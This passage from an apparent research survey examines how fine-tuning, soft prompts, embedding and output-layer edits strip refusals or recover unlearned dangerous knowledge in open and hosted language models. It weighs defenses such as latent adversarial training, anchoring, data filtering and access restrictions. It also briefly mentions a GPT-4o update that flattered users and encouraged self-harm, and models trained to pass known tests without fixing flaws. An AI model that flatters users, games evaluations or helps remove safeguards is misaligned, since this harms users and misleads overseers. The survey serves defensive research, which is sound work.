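| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

With representation rerouting, tampering raised accuracy by 40 points, while text prompts alone raised it by only 2, so a test that used only prompts would make the method look far more robust than it is. TAR held up best, but the model it produced could barely carry on a conversation.

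Che and colleagues use one score to measure both forgetting and usefulness. They subtract the drop in general ability from the drop in dangerous knowledge, then divide by the drop that perfect forgetting would cause. For representation rerouting, accuracy on the biology test fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, while perfect forgetting would have lowered accuracy by 0.45, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. For TAR, accuracy on the biology test fell by 0.42 but general ability fell by 0.38, so it scored only 0.09. They calculate the score before anyone tampers with the model, which is why representation rerouting scored highest even though tampering undid most of its effect.

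Harmful fine-tuning was especially effective at recovering the knowledge, and 16 steps were enough to undo leading methods. The success of fine-tuning, and of attacks that altered input embeddings or hidden states, correlated with the success of text prompts. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt did, so an evaluator can use it as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, though a new kind of prompt could break this observed pattern.

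Many of the tests were partly redundant, since three principal components (combined measures) captured 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on different models. But the most important component separated the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning from all the other attacks, including changes to the input embeddings, so testing a model's resistance to fine-tuning can't replace testing its resistance to changes at the input. Part of this separation may come from the size of the effects, because this kind of analysis gives more weight to attacks whose results vary more.

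None of the six kinds of tampering, nor any of the nine in TamperBench, edited the output layer alone. Chen and colleagues showed that a correction attached after the output layer can restore lost refusals, so changes there can affect whether a model refuses. It is still unclear how well current defenses withstand a harmful edit to that layer.

### Training against altered internal vectors

Latent adversarial training exposes a model to altered hidden states during safety training. At each step, the software looks for the small change δ to a hidden state h that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that damage. In its simplest form, the objective is

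min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h + δ; θ)],

where ε limits the size of the change.

Training a model to keep refusing when its hidden states are shifted by up to a limit, ε, should give some protection against edits at the input, because those edits reach the later layers as altered hidden states. The protection depends on ε. Suppose that refusal scores 1 point higher than compliance, and that moving the hidden state one unit in the worst direction reduces this lead by 1 point. Training with ε = 2 might raise the lead to just over 2 points, enough to withstand any shift of up to two units. An edit that shifts the state five units in the worst direction would still make the model comply. The vectors in a soft prompt or an edited matrix can be any length, although extreme ones may make the model incoherent.

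Latent adversarial training has no direct effect on output-only tuning, because such tuning doesn't change the hidden states for a given text. It might help indirectly if the blocks learned to return to refusing after a compliant opening.

The measured benefits of latent adversarial training are modest. In the unlearning experiment, adding it to RMU made almost no difference to how much knowledge attacks recovered. The best prompt raised accuracy by 7 points with it and 8 points without it, and the best tampering attack raised accuracy by 32 points with it and 31 without it. TamperBench included two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained against altered internal states, and neither was among the defenses for which Hossain and colleagues saw even partial improvement. In the workshop talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a researcher who had spent years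 on latent adversarial training said it had helped but had not solved the problem.

Kuo and colleagues tried a related remedy that included removing the refusal direction as part of a model's safety training. It reduced the success of the simple changes they had tested by 10% to 20%. Training against one known change helps somewhat, but a change to the input or output matrix can move hidden states in many other directions.

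### Anchoring safe representations

A soft prompt can also serve as a teacher. Shin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGT*, first froze a model and trained a single input vector that made it refuse harmful requests. They then trained a copy of the model to refuse without the vector. For each harmful request x, the copy learned to reproduce the hidden states that the original model had when it received the vector φ as well. The loss is the average squared distance over all L layers:

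(1/L) × Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_original(φ, x)‖².

Another term keeps the hidden states of harmless requests away from those the vector would produce, so the copy doesn't refuse everything. Because the training changes many layers toward a refusal the model could already produce, Shin and colleagues expected it to be harder to undo than a defense that only disrupts harmful processing.

The result was tested by fine-tuning all the weights on harmful data. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average harmfulness on one set of requests, as rated by a judge from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful).

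| Version | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 1.57 | 1.75 | 2.89 | 3.58 |
| Booster | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.85 | 3.26 |
| SGT | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.56 | 3.08 |

SGT delayed the damage but did not prevent it. If harmfulness rose steadily between the last two measurements, the SGT model reached a harmfulness score of 2.89 after about 475 steps, compared with 300 for the standard model and about 450 for Booster. Booster also did well here, but in TamperBench it gave almost no protection to the chat models once the attacker could search for better settings. SGT's advantage might shrink in the same way.

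There is little reason to expect anchoring to hold against tuning at the input. The copy learned to reach safe hidden states from the ordinary vectors for the words in a harmful request. Tuning the embedding rows would give it different vectors, and the loss sets no target for those. Shin and colleagues added small random changes while training φ, but these stabilize the teacher's signal, not the finished model's response to edited input.

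The outlook is slightly better for defending against edits to the output layer. If anchoring made the final hidden states of different harmful requests nearly identical, it would be hard to edit the output layer so that it gave each request a suitable answer. But an edited layer could still produce a compliant first word, and the blocks would continue from there. A useful test would measure whether the anchored model returns to refusing after such an opening.

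### Filtering the pretraining data

The defenses so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep it from coming out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If the model never learns that material, removing its refusals exposes much less.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data should work better against end-only tuning than the other remedies. A soft prompt or edited output layer mostly selects among behaviors the transformer blocks can already produce. Kuo and colleagues similarly note that fine-tuning often removes refusals without adding knowledge. Unlearning after pretraining is a poor substitute because the knowledge can be recovered. Schwinn and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten facts with soft prompts, and in experiments by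 Che and colleagues, most of the dangerous knowledge came back after tampering.

The input and output layers are large enough to store some new knowledge, however. Zhong and Andreas measured a capacity of 0.41 bits per trained parameter in random networks, and at that rate the two matrices of Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 54 megabytes. This estimate is very rough because it comes from small networks that memorized random numbers. Isolated facts are also less useful than an understanding of how to apply them. An attacker would need to have the missing information already, and could then put it in the prompt instead.

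Tests of filtering need to measure whether answers are correct, because a filtered model that has lost its refusals could earn a high StrongREJECT score with false instructions. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench so that it can evaluate defenses that rely on a model's ignorance, but their experiments cover only refusal. A knowledge test such as WMDP-Bio, run before and after separately tuning the input and output layers, would be more informative.

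Filtering also has to remove the right material. A developer can remove specialized biology more easily than the ordinary knowledge behind harassment or fraud, so preventing harassment and fraud still depends on the model refusing. One of the three models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* had safety measures built into its pretraining, but simple changes still substantially increased its rate of harmful replies.

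## Whether access to the end layers should be restricted

If a few trained vectors at the input can undo most of a model's refusals, one response would be to restrict access to the input and output layers. Such a restriction would be worthwhile only if five premises held:

1. Tuning only the ends can weaken a model's safeguards.
2. People need access to those layers to do it.
3. A developer can withhold the layers without defeating the purpose of giving access.
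4. Users can't cheaply rebuild what the developer withholds.
5. No equally cheap way to weaken the safeguards remains.

The first premise has good support for soft prompts. For the two matrices the evidence is only indirect.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. As the previous section explained, code that changes the vectors entering or leaving the blocks can have the same effect as many edits to the matrices. Control over those vectors is therefore what matters, and whoever runs the blocks has it. The other three premises depend on how the developer releases the model.

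### Full open-weight release

The fifth premise fails in a full release because users can tune the blocks too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even if a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, that tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, so some users don't need to tune anything.

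The third premise also fails, because a downloaded model can't take in or produce text without its input and output matrices. If the developer runs the input and output steps on a server instead, the release is only partial.

A restriction would also come too late for models whose weights are already public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because nobody can recall the existing copies, and the model has over 3 million downloads a month.

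### Partial release

In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a possible stage before an open-weight release, though they don't count it as one in the usual sense.

Suppose the server keeps both matrices. For every token of a reply, the user's computer sends the final hidden state, and the server picks a token and returns its input vector. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds 50 seconds to a 1,000-token reply. The model also stops working offline, which rules out uses such as driving and robotics. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) points out that these uses can't rely on a remote server.

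The user loses privacy too, because the server sees every token of the prompt and the reply. In split deployments designed for privacy, the user typically holds the first and last parts of the model and the provider holds the middle, as *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes. This protection is imperfect. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple attack on the vectors leaving the user's computer recovered about 59% of the tokens when that computer ran the first two layers, and about 35% when it ran the first eight. A rule that kept the end layers on the developer's server would remove even this partial protection.

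Seeing the text helps a developer who is worried about misuse. The server can run filters that the user can't switch off, and the developer can cut off access. The developer loses both protections if the user rebuilds the missing layers.

The embedding matrix is hard to keep secret in this arrangement. A token's input vector doesn't depend on context, so a server that returns these vectors reveals the matrix one row at a time. Someone with no access to the original might also train a substitute. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) builds on the earlier BERT experiment, which trained a new embedding matrix for frozen blocks on ordinary unlabeled text. The unembedding matrix is a linear map, so enough pairs of hidden states and full vocabulary scores determine it exactly. A server that returns only the chosen token reveals much less. In a model with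 tied embeddings, revealing either matrix reveals both.

Whole transformer layers can be much harder to replace, depending on their position. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) hid different layers of five models and tried to copy them by training replacements on each model's outputs. The table shows the copy's average benchmark score as a share of the original's for four of the models.

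| Model | Only the last block hidden | One or more bottom blocks hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding the last block barely protected the models, while hiding a few percent of the parameters at the bottom worked as well as hiding everything. The copies in the last two columns scored almost nothing on code and math, and most of their remaining points came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing helps. With about ten times as much training data, the copy of Llama 2 7B rose from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last block was missing, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the bottom was missing.

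Huang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about an idealized, infinitely deep network of attention layers. If the replaced layer is early enough, its errors pass through so many later layers that the final vectors for all tokens lie along a single line. If the replaced layer comes later, this collapse need not happen.

The results may overstate the protection. When everything was hidden, the attack did little better than guessing, so it was too weak to show how much easier it is to replace one block than a whole model. A better-funded attempt might reveal a large difference. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but researchers don't yet understand how the effort required changes with the model's size or the choice of hidden layers. Huang and colleagues partly answer this for transformer blocks, but they didn't test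 hiding the embedding matrix alone.

Refusals may not be safe even if the weights of the bottom blocks stay secret. The design is attractive partly because it still lets users customize the model. They can tune the upper blocks without the weights of the hidden ones, and on six tasks the results were within 4% of those from tuning the full model. Users could also fine-tune away refusals this way, so the fifth premise fails again. Hiding the bottom blocks would obstruct the usual way of training a soft prompt, but a user could insert vectors at the first exposed block instead.

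A developer could instead put the sensitive layers in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) does this with the embedding layer, though to protect private data and the model's parameters, not its refusals. These environments have too little memory and are too slow to run a whole large model, so designers run most of it on ordinary chips, sometimes with the weights disguised. *Game of Arrows* found that an attacker could recover the disguised weights in existing schemes.

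Another approach, *Taylor Unswift* (2024), releases transformed weights that are hard to convert back and deliberately slow to run. The slowness might deter someone from generating a million spam messages, but not from getting one dangerous answer.

### Hosted services

The case for restriction is stronger when the provider runs the whole model, because users then can't change the blocks between the input and output layers. A provider can grant four kinds of access to the input and output layers separately.

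| Permission | What it gives the user | Examples of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding inputs | Control over the vectors that enter the first block | Not an input type in OpenAI's chat interface; optional in vLLM |
| Soft-prompt tuning | Trained vectors for repeated use | Depends on whether the provider or the user trains them |
| Adjustable token scores | A fixed increase or decrease in chosen tokens' scores | Available for some OpenAI models |
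| Returned probabilities | Information about the output, but no control over it | Available for some OpenAI and Google models |

**Raw embedding inputs.** OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists text, images, audio and files as types of user input, but not embeddings. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, accepts embeddings if the operator turns the option on. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* tells operators to enable it only for trusted users, but the stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. By default, vLLM also limits each such input to 2 GiB of memory once unpacked, because a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes (vLLM's *Security* guide).

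NVIDIA's package for hosting models offers the feature only when it runs on vLLM, according to the company's *Prompt Embeddings* page. The page lists several legitimate uses, including storing the vectors of common prompts and hiding confidential text from the server. The privacy benefit is doubtful unless the user transforms the input vectors further, because a server with the embedding matrix can match each ordinary vector to its token.

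All five premises come close to holding for permission to send raw embedding vectors. Soft prompts can weaken refusals, a user of a hosted model needs this permission to insert one, and most customers only send text. Rebuilding the embedding matrix wouldn't help a user without the permission, because the server wouldn't accept their vectors. The fifth premise is the least certain, because users may have substitutes. They can still try adversarial text, and some models accept images, which an encoder turns into vectors that enter alongside the text. But Che and colleagues found that tampering often recovered far more hidden knowledge than text prompts did, so text isn't always an equally good substitute. If soft prompts still work well against current models, providers have a reasonable case for denying raw embedding inputs to anonymous users.

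**Soft-prompt tuning.** Whether to restrict access depends mainly on who trains the vectors. If the provider trains them from a customer's examples, it can inspect the examples and test the tuned model before anyone uses it. If the customer uploads finished vectors, the provider has no text to inspect and can only test the tuned model. vLLM has a similar restriction for low-rank adapters. Loading them while the server is running is off by default, and the security guide advises against enabling it for untrusted clients.

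Restricting soft prompts would achieve little if the same service let customers fine-tune the blocks without checks. The operator also has to secure the server. In vLLM, some functions work without an access key, including one that can replace the model's weights. The guide recommends putting the server behind software that allows access only to the functions users need.

OpenAI lets users of some models add a bias between −100 and 100 to a token's logit. In the kettle example, "stove" had a logit of 2.5 and "moon" had −1, so a bias of −3.5 on "stove" would make them equally probable. A bias of 100 practically forces the model to choose the token.

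This is a very limited form of unembedding edit. It changes ⟨h, uᵢ⟩ to ⟨h, uᵢ⟩ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is the same for every hidden state. Like the constant in the toy output layer, it can make a particular opening more or less likely, but it can't by itself distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It could still weaken safeguards that depend on the first few words of a reply.

**Returned probabilities.** For models that support it, OpenAI's interface can return the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Someone can use these to search for prompts that change the model's behavior, or to learn something about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output layers of some commercial models through their public interfaces, and providers then changed those interfaces.

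Access to token scores and probabilities has become inconsistent in newer models. Microsoft lists both among the features that its hosted reasoning models don't support, and a user on OpenAI's forum quoted an error message stating that probabilities weren't available for reasoning models (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*). Google began offering probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but users later reported that requests for them had begun to fail on Gemini 3 models (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). Another user, J_Kvt, couldn't get them from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash and asked Google whether this was a bug or deliberate (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). None of these sources shows that access was limited for safety reasons.

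### The case for keeping access open

Auditors have the strongest claim to this access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies will miss serious problems. The auditor can't test every possible prompt, so the results depend on which ones they think of. The developer can also train the model to behave well on a known test without fixing the underlying flaw.

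Auditors can search for unsafe behavior more efficiently when they have access to a model's internal vectors. They can adjust a vector gradually, using the model's gradients to choose each change, whereas text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by small amounts. A model that behaves safely even when an auditor alters its vectors therefore gives stronger assurance than one that has only passed tests with text.

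A failure is harder to interpret, since an altered vector may not correspond to any prompt a user could type. But Che and colleagues found a correlation between tampering and text attacks, which suggests that failures still give some information about ordinary use.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious, calling the ability to query a model the minimum for an informative audit and noting that this carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because the minimum for any audit may not be enough for a thorough one. An auditor may need only outputs to check whether a hiring tool treats two groups differently, but probably needs deeper access to check whether knowledge of dangerous biology has actually been removed from a model.

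Interpretability researchers need access to the end layers for other reasons. Without the unembedding matrix, for example, they couldn't use the logit lens. They could still study the middle layers, but would find it harder to connect those layers to words.

Some protective methods need the same access as the attacks. Training a safety prompt with a method such as DRO requires gradients at the input, and using the prompt requires permission to insert vectors. People who adapt models to other languages also need to add rows to the input and output matrices. A ban on this access would stop their work along with the misuse.

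An operator, such as a company that runs a chatbot, could be allowed to train and insert a protective soft prompt, while the public could send only text. This would preserve most protective uses in a hosted service, but it wouldn't help independent researchers, who may not work for any operator.

### Alternatives to a ban

Researchers could get deeper access without receiving a copy of the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors submit code, which they could first develop on a mock version, and the developer's servers run it on the real model. In another, auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. As an example of on-site inspection, Casper, Ezell and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could add penalties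 for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

The details of such access matter more than whether it includes weights. Sharing a few weights probably carries little risk, but sharing the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Logits are the product of the unembedding matrix and the final hidden states, so a researcher who received complete logits and those hidden states could work out the matrix. A provider might reasonably allow access to either the logits or the hidden states and review requests for both.

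Vetting also lets whoever controls it turn critics away. Without a legal requirement, developers have strong incentives to limit outside scrutiny, and a process they control could favor friendly auditors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute.

A provider can screen ordinary customers' tuning jobs by checking the training examples for harmful content. But customers may disguise harmful examples, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list reliably detecting such disguises as an open technical problem. Harmless examples can also weaken safeguards, as the chat summaries did in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, and a screen for harmful content would presumably have passed that data.

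Testing the tuned model would catch many of these cases, whichever layers the tuning changed. The provider could test every tuned version on harmful requests and borderline harmless ones, and decline to host any version that does much worse than the original. The tests would probably still miss a change that only a rare token activates.

Testing after tuning is also useful before an open-weight release, when the developer can still decide not to publish, but it is rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

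Signed releases let users detect hidden changes to downloaded models. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that publisher and hasn't changed since. If the publisher signed the embedding matrix, the blocks and the unembedding matrix separately, someone who downloads a copy with a new vocabulary could confirm that its blocks are the official ones and inspect only the two matrices.

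A signature on a model's files doesn't show whether the model is safe, and a user who wants a model without refusals can ignore it. But it protects people who would otherwise trust a tampered copy. A ban on access to the layers wouldn't protect them once the files are public.

Researchers have other ways to trace the origin of unsigned copies. They can reconstruct the family tree of a group of models from their weights alone, or test whether two models were trained independently. Copies in which only the ends have changed should be especially easy to trace, since their blocks still match the original's exactly. A developer can also hide an identifying pattern, or watermark, in the weights. A watermark in the blocks would survive edits to the ends. Some watermarks instead depend on how the software picks tokens, and these disappear when a user changes the software.

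These methods could help a site such as Hugging Face find modified copies that break its rules. The site would still have to test what each copy does, because a change to an embedding matrix might add a language or remove a safeguard.
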